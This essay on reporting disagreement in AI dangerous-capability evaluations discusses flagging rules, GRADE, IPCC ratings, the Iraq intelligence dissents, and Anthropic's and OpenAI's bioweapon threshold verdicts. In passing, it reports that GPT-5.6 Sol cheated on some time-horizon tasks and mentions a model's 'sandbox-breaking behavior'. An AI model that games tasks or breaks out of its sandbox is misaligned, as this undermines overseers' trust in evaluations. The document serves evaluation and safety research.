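Bousetouane's experiments include a disagreement that the confidence figure could not have revealed. A customer-support agent received a median score of 6.6 when a large model ran the evaluation and 9.0 when a small model ran it. The jurors within each evaluation could have agreed perfectly, and the scores would still have differed by 2.4 points. Bousetouane recommends having a large model rescore such cases before deciding whether to deploy the agent.

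### METR's three figures for one model

A spread is hardest to interpret when it comes from a choice about method. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

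Publishing only one of these figures would have hidden a more than twentyfold difference. Publishing a mean and standard deviation would have been little better. Even if the highest figure were exactly 270 hours, the mean would be 117 hours and the standard deviation 135, so one standard deviation below the mean would be a negative length of time. The three figures differ because they count cheating differently, so they are not independent measurements scattered around a true value, and running more tasks would not settle how to count cheating. Readers need each figure with its scoring rule, along with METR's warning that none of the figures is robust.

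## The case for explicit disagreement flags

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were more useful than an average because METR explained that it had counted cheating differently in each. A disagreement flag provides this kind of explanation when sources conflict. For model A, the mean and standard deviation show only that the sources differ. A flag would explain that the benchmark result is close to its threshold while the trial result is far below its own, and that the trial used an earlier version of the model. It would also identify a further test to show whether the version difference matters.

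Like a dashboard, a flag doesn't require evaluators to assign weights to the evidence. A flagging rule also makes it harder for them to settle a conflict in private. When specialists' judgment conflicts with a trial's results, the easiest course is to conclude that one is flawed and report only the other. Evaluators who have committed to a flagging rule have to publish the conflict first and then defend whichever side they take.

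### Inconsistency in medicine and climate science

Medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They can lower a rating if studies differ and nobody can explain why. In the procedure described in *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025), reviewers write down a few hypotheses about what might make the studies differ, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each effect before looking at the results. They then compare the results, check how far the confidence intervals overlap, and see whether the results are on opposite sides of the threshold that matters. If a hypothesis convincingly explains the difference, they report the groups separately. Otherwise they report a single result with a lower rating.

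Because of the threshold check, reviewers don't have to lower the rating every time studies differ. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of 13 studies of a local painkiller after knee replacement, with pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale. I² was about 95%, but 12 of the 13 studies favoured the treatment, so reviewers asking only whether it reduces pain would have no reason to lower the rating. If they asked whether it reduces pain by at least 10 millimetres, they should lower the rating, because five studies would be below the threshold and eight at or above it. Two uplift trials that found rises of 25 and 60 points would differ a great deal, but they wouldn't conflict on a 20-point threshold because both results exceed it.

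Writing the hypotheses down beforehand makes it harder to explain a conflict away. In a review of when to start HIV treatment in patients who also had tuberculosis, the reviewers predicted that early treatment would be worse for people with low counts of a certain immune cell. The results leaned the other way, though chance could explain the difference. Without a recorded prediction, the reviewers could have claimed to have expected either result. Similarly, a developer who thinks a trial might understate uplift because beginners use AI badly could predict, before the trial, that practised users will benefit more. Under GRADE, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims such a difference between groups.

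AI evaluators should think carefully before copying GRADE's practice of lowering certainty when studies conflict. In medicine, this usually leads to caution, because a panel that is less certain of a drug's benefit has less reason to recommend it. But a developer that becomes less certain of a benchmark's warning because a trial's results conflict with it may feel less need for safeguards.

Reviewers also find it hard to distinguish inconsistency (disagreement between studies) from imprecision (uncertainty because the studies are small). *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* proposes comparing how many decision thresholds the fixed-effect and random-effects intervals each cross. For the two biology studies of beginners, the fixed-effect interval (1.9 to 4.1) excludes a ratio of 1 (no effect), while the random-effects interval (0.9 to 7.1) includes it. The extra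 uncertainty comes from disagreement between the studies, so a report should identify inconsistency as the main problem.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence and agreement separately. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, asked author teams to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate agreement as low, medium or high. Teams give a level of confidence or a probability when evidence is robust and agreement is high. When only one of these conditions holds, they do so if possible and otherwise report the two ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings.

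On these scales, a team might give model A "medium evidence, low agreement" and model B "medium evidence, high agreement", even though both models' scores average 0.55. The guidance also warns against using "about as likely as not", the IPCC's phrase for a probability of 33 to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. A middling risk score such as model A's can be misused in the same way.

"Low agreement" doesn't identify which sources disagree, so the IPCC also requires a "traceable account" in the chapter itself, describing the evidence and how the team reached its judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own assessments before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. A red team could do the same, so that its flags record disagreements that would otherwise be lost in the meeting.

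### The dissents on Iraq

American intelligence agencies record dissent by name. In October 2002 they produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. According to the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and saw its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as part of the compelling evidence that it was trying to enrich uranium.

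The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed. It accepted that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get the means to build them. But it did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing "an integrated and comprehensive approach", and it declined to predict when Iraq could have a weapon. INR also doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium. Technical experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to enrichment, and INR thought they were far more likely meant for artillery rockets. Its reasons included the very large quantities Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and how little Iraq did to keep the purchases secret.

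INR's statement has most of what a good flag needs. It identifies who disagrees, on which piece of evidence and why. It also distinguishes a lack of good evidence for a programme from evidence that no programme existed, since INR acknowledged that Iraq might be pursuing one.

The public never saw this statement before the war. The CIA released an unclassified paper a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared it with the classified estimate in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The unclassified paper left out the dissents by the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force, and used phrases such as "most analysts assess" instead. It also left out a box giving the confidence levels of the main judgments.

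The public paper said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. But readers could not tell that "some" included the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading nuclear experts, or that the four agencies that analyse every kind of intelligence were evenly split. The majority in the classified estimate depended on two other agencies that mainly collect intelligence. A public report on an AI model could mislead in the same way if it described a benchmark and four similar tests as "most evaluations" and a large trial as "one evaluation".

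The officials who drafted the estimate defended the vague wording on security grounds. If they had revealed that an American agency believed the rocket explanation, Iraq could have used that explanation as a cover story. AI evaluators face a related problem, because explaining exactly where a model fails at a dangerous task might help someone work around the failure. Evaluators could give a regulator the full explanation and still tell the public which sources disagree.

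The estimate also shows why the absence of a flag is weak evidence of agreement. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry, quotes an INR analyst who disagreed that an Iraqi drone was probably meant to deliver biological weapons. The Air Force had recorded a dissent on this point, but INR didn't join it, which the analyst attributed to "the speed of the process". The agencies had completed the estimate in three weeks, though the job normally takes months. AI evaluators also face release deadlines, so a flagging procedure should ask each specialist to record agreement or disagreement, and treat silence as neither.

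Analysts who really do agree can still be wrong. The key judgments contain no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles of either after the invasion. A reader who trusted every unflagged claim would have been badly misled.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and the two doctors

Statisticians have tried to measure conflict directly, so that a flag doesn't depend on someone choosing to dissent. In Dempster–Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, each source divides a total "mass" of 1 among the possible answers. A source can also leave some of its mass uncommitted if it doesn't know. The conflict between two sources is:

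K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), for every pair of answers B and C that cannot both be true

Here m₁(B) is the mass that the first source gives to answer B, and m₂(C) is the mass that the second gives to C. K ranges from 0, when the sources don't conflict, to 1, when every answer the first supports is incompatible with every answer the second supports. Dempster's rule combines the sources by discarding the conflicting products and dividing the rest by 1 − K, so that the total is 1 again.

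The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous example of what can go wrong. One doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Assuming that the patient has only one of these conditions, the products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
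| First doctor: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (agreement) |

K is 0.9999, and the only product left is the 0.0001 for a tumour. Dividing it by 1 − K gives 1, so the rule returns certainty that the patient has a tumour, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the inputs caused the problem. Each doctor gave no mass to the other's diagnosis, so a tumour is the only answer that neither excluded. If each doctor had left 10% uncommitted and scaled down the other figures proportionally, the combined result would be about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, 1% for a tumour and 5% uncommitted. But K would still be 0.81. A modest change in the inputs completely changes the combined answer, while K indicates a serious conflict in both cases. An evaluator who uses Dempster's rule should therefore report K next to the result.

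*Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment with Explicit Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses K to decide when a person should examine a company's accounts. Three programs separately estimate the chance that the company will have to correct its accounts within two years. One reads the managers' commentary, one uses financial ratios, and one reads the auditors' notes on the most difficult parts of the audit. The closer a program's estimate is to 50%, the more of that program's mass the system leaves uncommitted. The system then calculates K for each pair of programs and flags the case for human review if the highest K exceeds 0.3.

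The threshold of 0.3 is demanding. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, two programs that estimate 90% and 10% have a K of only 0.23, so they wouldn't trigger a review. Their estimates would have to be about 92% and 8%. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold using their own data, and an AI evaluator who borrowed it might miss conflicts that most people would consider obvious.

They also looked at what happened when the programs disagreed, using 3,200 annual reports from large American companies. When all three programs rated the risk low, 5% of the companies later corrected their accounts, compared with 52% when all three rated it high. In the other 365 cases, where the programs disagreed, the rate was about 27%, calculated from the published figures. This is better evidence for flagging disagreement than Epstein's wargame, where the judges' spread had almost no connection with changed outcomes.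 However, an average of the three estimates would also put a mixed case in the middle, so the 27% doesn't show that the conflict itself adds information.

More than half of all the corrections came from companies that all three programs had rated low, so no conflict measure could have flagged those cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and have not tested the system in a live audit.

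### Bayesian tests for conflict

K depends on how each source expresses its uncertainty as mass. Another approach is to calculate whether two bodies of evidence support the same value of a quantity. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extend an earlier technique called node-splitting. They divide the evidence about a quantity into two independent groups, estimate the quantity from each group separately, and work out the probability distribution of the difference, δ. The "conflict p-value" is then:

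p = 2 × min(Pr(δ ≤ 0), 1 − Pr(δ ≤ 0))

If the two estimates are close, δ is about as likely to be positive as negative, and p is near 1. A small p indicates a strong conflict, so Presanis and colleagues concede the name is something of a misnomer.

In the earlier example, the specialists expected beginners' success rate to rise by 40 points, and the trial found a rise of 2. If the specialists' 95% range ran from about 20 to 60 points, the conflict p-value would be about 0.0005. If it ran from about 0 to 80, the p-value would be 0.06, which is too high to count as a conflict at the usual 5% level. Evaluators can't use this test on a bare rating of 8 out of 10. They need to ask the specialists how uncertain they are about an effect that the trial also measured.

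With two direct estimates like these, the test gives essentially the same answer as Cochran's Q. It is more useful when much of the evidence is indirect. In one example, Presanis and colleagues estimate how common HIV is from many sources, few of which measure it directly. An AI evaluator could similarly build a model that predicts beginners' success from benchmark scores, then compare the prediction with a trial. A small p-value could mean that the benchmark or the trial was misleading, or that the assumed link between scores and success was wrong. The evaluator would still have to investigate which.

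### A rule for capability evidence

An AI developer could combine these practices into a simple rule. The version here is an illustration, and its cut-offs have no special authority. Before testing, the developer writes down a question about a risk and lists the tests that bear on it. It then issues a flag if both of these conditions hold:

- one result is within 10% of its threshold, or above it
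- another result is below a quarter of its threshold, and its 95% interval excludes the threshold.

Model A gets a flag because its benchmark result is at 0.95 of the threshold while its trial result is at 0.15, and the trial's interval (−6 to +12 points) excludes the 20-point threshold. Model B gets no flag because all its results are at 0.55. The developer should still report separately that B's trial has not ruled out a dangerous effect.

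A strict version of GRADE's threshold check would not flag model A, since both results are below their thresholds. The 10% margin is there because a better prompt or a slightly newer version might add the four percentage points that would bring model A to the benchmark threshold. Any cut-off will still separate cases that are nearly identical. If model A had scored 71% on the benchmark instead of 76%, its score would be 0.89 of the threshold and would not be flagged. The developer should therefore publish the results whether or not they trigger a flag.

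The interval requirement prevents false alarms from noise. In the earlier example of two teams running the same trial, one found a rise of 5.5 points and the other a fall of 3.6. With a threshold of 5 points, these results would meet the other requirements for a flag. But the second team's interval extends to 9.5 points, so its trial cannot rule out a 5-point rise, and the rule issues no flag. The rule does flag the disagreement between the specialists and the trial, because that trial's interval stops well short of the 20-point threshold.

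The flag itself has to contain enough for someone else to check it and act on it. For model A, using the invented details from the dashboard, it might read:

| What to record | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Question | Does access to the model raise beginners' success rate by 20 points? |
| Conflicting results | Benchmark: 76%, threshold 80%. Trial: 3-point rise (−6 to +12), threshold 20 points |
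| Weaknesses of each source | Benchmark is nearly saturated and has no human user. Trial used an earlier version, and its participants had little practice with AI |
| Possible explanations, written down before testing | The model improved between versions, or beginners couldn't make good use of it |
| What would settle it | Run the benchmark on the earlier version. If the score is similar, repeat the trial with trained participants |
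| Treatment until then | Apply the safeguards for a model that has crossed the threshold |
| Responsibility | A named person and a deadline |
| Dissent | The name or role of anyone who disagrees with this account, and their reasons |

The question and the conflicting results belong in the report's summary. As another INR analyst told the Senate inquiry, many readers of intelligence estimates stop after the key judgments.

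### Too many flags, weak studies and inaction

The rule could flag every model, because once a benchmark saturates, any well-run trial that finds little uplift will produce a flag. People who see the same warning on every report will probably stop reading it. A developer could avoid this by publishing one standing flag about the benchmark and the trials, and issuing a new flag for a model only when its results differ from that pattern. It should also issue only one flag per question, however many pairs of tests conflict.

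Statistical tests for conflict can also raise false alarms. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) points out that the location of a conflict in a complex model is often unclear, so analysts have to search the whole model. If they run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no conflict exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the cut-off for each test to 0.25% brings that chance back to about 5% but makes real conflicts easier to miss.

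A flag can also create false balance by presenting a weak study and a strong one as equals. Requiring the reassuring study's interval to exclude the developer's threshold removes part of this problem, because a small trial usually can't do so. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, the interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That trial could serve as the reassuring side of a flag if the threshold were a tripling of the success rate, but not if it were a doubling.

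The rule deliberately sets no such requirement for the alarming result, because a missed danger would do more harm than a false alarm. But this allows a poor benchmark to cast doubt on an excellent trial. When that happens, the evaluator should state which source it trusts more and why, as the IPCC does in its traceable accounts. A flag shows that two sources conflict, and it doesn't oblige anyone to give them equal weight.

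The most serious objection is that a developer could publish a flag and carry on as before. A list of points for and against a conclusion, such as the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, can present the evidence candidly without committing the company to act on the conflict. INR's dissent was clear and well argued, but Congress still authorised the war. The flag for model A therefore includes a deadline and the safeguards that apply until someone settles the question. Those safeguards would be a burden if the trial turned out to be right, which gives the developer a reason to finish the checks quickly, but also a reason to avoid issuing flags at all. Somebody outside the company should therefore be able to apply the rule to the same results.

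## Whether single verdicts hide disagreement in developers' reports

Outsiders can apply a flagging rule only to results that the developer has published. Most of those appear in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is a good test of whether a single verdict hides disagreement. Anthropic had to answer a yes-or-no question about biological weapons with evidence on both sides, and it published much of that evidence.

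### The two thresholds

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners, without those filters. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

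The first, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce, world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would now need to take such a weapon from design to use.

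Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for previous models.

### The evidence for and against CB-2

Anthropic got its strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5 to produce a plan. Independent graders rated two of the three generalist pairs above all three specialist pairs for both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

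Two other results pointed the same way. Experts who red-teamed Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. Mythos 5 was also better than every other model Anthropic tested at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. The shells were of a harmless kind used in gene therapy. Earlier models did worse when Anthropic gave them potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5 did not, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment.

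The evidence against CB-2 came mostly from people who had worked with the model at length. They found that it reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an idea they considered new, and that it tended to make designs too complicated. They also found its strategic judgment poor. It carried out plans despite detecting flaws in them, and it offered optimistic plans that reviewers repeatedly forced it to revise or retract.

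In a separate exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan.

The crop exercise is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Every team used the model, so nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The result could also be luck, since a random ranking of the six teams would put generalists in the top two places one time in five. The task was to protect a crop, so the result may not carry over to weapons.

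Anthropic calls the exercise with five teams an uplift trial, but it describes no comparison group working without the model, so the exercise is closer to expert red teaming. In its chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and a comparison group of three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is too small for a precise estimate.

Most of these results measure different things and could all be true. A model might match a specialist at drafting a plan in two days and still be bad at coming up with original ideas. The conflict arises because CB-2 is about substituting for a specialist, which requires both. The evidence on judgment is harder to reconcile, because Anthropic inferred good judgment from the virus-shell task and poor judgment from the human exercises. Choosing a method for a computing problem may need a different kind of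 judgment from planning a long project, but Anthropic doesn't discuss the contrast.

Anthropic explains in general terms how it weighed the evidence. It gave less weight to impressive results on short, well-defined tests, because in its experience AI performs worse in real work than such tests suggest. It also noted that getting the best scientific results from a model still takes expertise in both science and AI, and acknowledged that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory.

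These reasons help explain the verdict, but they would apply equally to the next model. A developer that discounts strong test results on principle needs to say how strong a result would have to be to change its verdict. Anthropic doesn't say whether its verdict would have changed if all three generalist teams had won, or if one of the five scenario plans had survived.

### Mixed scores on the automated tests

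For CB-1, Anthropic set a level in advance for each automated test and would consider any score above it notable. Mythos 5 exceeded the level on two of the four tests. The last column of the table shows each score divided by its level.

| Test | Level set in advance | Mythos 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.56 | 2.53 |
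| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 10 of 10 targets | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |

The mean of the four ratios is 1.21, which would put the model over the threshold, but this is almost entirely due to the Virology Capabilities Test. The mean of the other three is 0.77. The illustrative flagging rule would probably flag a conflict, because the virology result is far above its level and the screening result is below a quarter of its level.

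The first virology task also shows why a score needs an explanation. The less capable Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on it, just above the level, so a pass-or-fail report would have shown the newer Mythos 5 as safer. Anthropic compared the answers and found that those from Mythos 5 were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks, so it concluded that the model had not become less capable. The explanation is plausible, and it led Anthropic to discount a reassuring result, but a developer with the same freedom could explain away an alarming one.

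None of this affected Anthropic's decision to apply the CB-1 safeguards. Anthropic described the automated scores as one indicator among several, and said the results from red teaming and the crop exercise would have led it to apply the safeguards anyway.

The flagging rule would have been more useful for CB-2, where the verdict was in doubt, but nobody could apply it to the main evidence. Anthropic set warning levels for its two automated CB-2 tests but reports none for the crop exercise, the scenario exercise or the red teaming, so outsiders can't tell how close those results came to one. The level for the virus-shell task was no longer useful because every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had exceeded it. On the other automated test, designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5 did better than three quarters of the 57 people who had taken it, enough to exceed the lower of two levels. Anthropic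 considers success on either test necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences or viral shells.

### What readers of the verdict miss

Anthropic's assessment of the danger from new weapons is much more worrying than a reader would assume from knowing only that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic places the model near the threshold and thinks it may already be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas. It also thinks the model can probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophe from such weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

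Anthropic disclosed the doubt about CB-2 in the executive summary, in the sentence after the verdict, along with the warning that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But the summary doesn't mention the crop exercise or the failed plans. A reader has to go about 20 pages into a document of more than 300 to learn which results conflicted.

Even there, a reader has to piece together some details that affect how much each result should count. For instance, the red teams and the scenario teams used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests, while the crop teams used the final version. Anthropic expects the two versions to have similar capabilities but did not compare them directly. A dashboard would show this information next to each result.

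The verdict also depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The June card already used the new wording, which requires the model to substitute for scarce experts.

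A verdict of "not crossed" would have been much harder to defend under the old wording, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The new threshold may well be better, since a search engine also helps people and it is hard to say when help becomes significant. But verdicts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, because they are based on different thresholds.

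### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

Anthropic added safeguards even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biology research and pass blocked requests in its apps to a less capable model. It also planned a programme to give vetted researchers access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore still responded to the evidence against its single verdict, and someone who inferred the company's actions from that verdict would have been wrong.

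Anthropic added this protection but kept its existing security controls. It conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for example by stealing it, but did not think such states were currently prioritising this.

Because these safeguards did not follow from a crossed threshold, Anthropic could also adjust them without revisiting the verdict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November, by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says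 the safeguards are as robust as before.

Fewer blocks don't necessarily mean less safety. In June, Anthropic had said that it designed the filters to catch as much as possible so that it could launch sooner, and that it would make them more precise later. The changes may be that promised improvement. But outsiders who see only an unchanged verdict and a falling number of blocks can't tell whether the filters have become more accurate or more permissive.

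### Four cards with the same verdict

Anthropic reached the same CB-2 verdict in at least three more cards over the next five months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. The company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, quotes and criticises the Mythos 5.2 card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

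| Model | CB-2 verdict | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Not crossed | A much less clear judgment than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Not crossed | Some uncertainty remained |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Not crossed | It had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Not crossed | Highly capable at reviewing literature, but a poor judge of what is new |

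The second column does not show whether the models were getting closer to the threshold. The third gives a little more information, but Anthropic's reason for Opus 5.5 makes sense only to someone who knows the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1. Explaining a verdict by comparison with the previous model saves space and highlights what has changed, but small improvements can then add up without anyone reconsidering the original argument. Mowshowitz raises this worry about a different part of the Mythos 5.2 card, where Anthropic updates its case about the risk of misaligned behaviour.

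The biology results for Mythos 5.2 were mixed again. Teams worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Yet no report on record had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants judged how much the model helped them, and graders judged whether the plans would work, so both could be right. A risk report that gave only the participants' answers would make the model look far more dangerous than one that gave only the graders' scores.

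A team of experts on such viruses submitted the highest-rated report, whereas in June generalists had. The graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the November work without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The average estimate in June was 72.5 days, but for a different task, so the fall doesn't mean that the newer model was less useful. Tracking the trend would require using the same task for each model.

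Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. He writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment by feel. He thinks these judgments are usually good, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

He also disputes the card's verdict on whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of its rate of progress, and the company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not caused one. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. METR had just estimated the acceleration for a later internal model at about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3.

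The verdict of "not crossed" therefore depended on an estimate barely below the threshold, with an interval that extended above it. Readers needed the interval more than the verdict. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its planned share sale that it had determined the threshold was met. The policy applies when the company observes or expects such an acceleration, and Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models. The two statements can be consistent, but someone who read only one would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the other.

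### Treating a model as "High" as a precaution

OpenAI has handled unclear evidence differently. In July 2025, it classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in the biological and chemical category. It conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High. It used almost the same words about its GPT-5 reasoning model the following month. It applied the safeguards for a High model in both cases.

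This practice separates what the evidence shows from what the company should do. The laboratory trial of beginners ran that summer and found no significant benefit from the models then available, but OpenAI did not have to wait for the result or decide how to weigh it against benchmark scores. The precaution made sense if OpenAI considered a missed danger worse than an unnecessary safeguard.

The classification is less useful as a description of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again states that the company is "treating" its three new models as High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity. SecureBio tested the most capable of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on every biology and biosecurity benchmark used. But the same label would fit a model that had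 clearly crossed the threshold, one with conflicting results, and one that nobody had tested enough to show it was below the threshold. A developer could distinguish these cases by adding a few words, such as "High, confirmed by a trial" or "High, because the benchmark and the trial conflict".

OpenAI's wording sometimes hints at whether a classification is a finding or a decision. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to "reach" the Critical level in cybersecurity, which sounds like a finding, while "treating" a model as High sounds like a decision. Few readers would notice the difference, and a table of classifications wouldn't show it.

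Anthropic handles CB-1 much as OpenAI handles High. It says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, and it classified Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default because it saw no compelling evidence to the contrary. It did not adopt that default for CB-2. Instead, it looked for weaknesses that would disqualify the model, found two, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mixed evidence led to a "yes" for one threshold and a "no" for the other, partly because Anthropic started from different assumptions. Readers can't interpret a single verdict unless they know which way the developer resolves doubt.

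OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 relies partly on tests that have no such rule yet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model is asked for new methods in computational biology, and the accuracy of each method is graded separately from its novelty. This is sensible because a combined grade could not distinguish an original method that fails from a familiar one that works.

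A third test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete by itself. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Publishing the test early lets others examine it, but without a threshold, the result can't count clearly for or against a verdict.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new biological threats when given simple, open-ended prompts. They judged it weak at this because it struggled to combine known ideas into something creative. Reviewers of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 found similar weaknesses. The agreement makes the finding more credible, although the methods differed and only two experts took part in OpenAI's test. OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict but not the details, saying they could draw attention to dangerous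 ideas. Outsiders therefore have to trust the summary and can't tell whether the two experts disagreed.

Google DeepMind has used a level between "crossed" and "not crossed". In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical capability level itself. Such an alert shows that a model is getting close, unlike Anthropic's four identical CB-2 verdicts. It still does not show which tests disagreed, so readers have to look at the individual results to find out why the model was close.

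### The critics, and what a reporting standard can fix

Many of these complaints predate the 2026 cards. In the 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers often published strong results on dangerous capabilities and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining why. He also criticised them for not saying what results would change their minds. Epoch AI reviewed eight developers the same year and also raised the problem of saturated benchmarks.

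The Mythos 5 card answers the first of Stein-Perlman's criticisms fairly well. Anthropic lists its strongest evidence for CB-2, names the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, and explains why it discounts some good results, so anyone who disagrees can see which step to challenge. The card does not answer the second criticism, as Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2 shows. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the evaluations that mattered most, because these depended on specialists working with unfiltered models for hours or days.

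McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for such reports in *STREAM* (2025), which focuses on benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Under it, developers should explain which threat each test is relevant to, how they built and scored the test, which version of the model they tested and how they tried to get the model's best performance. They should also report the uncertainty in the scores, compare them with human performance where possible, and explain how the results support the overall conclusion.

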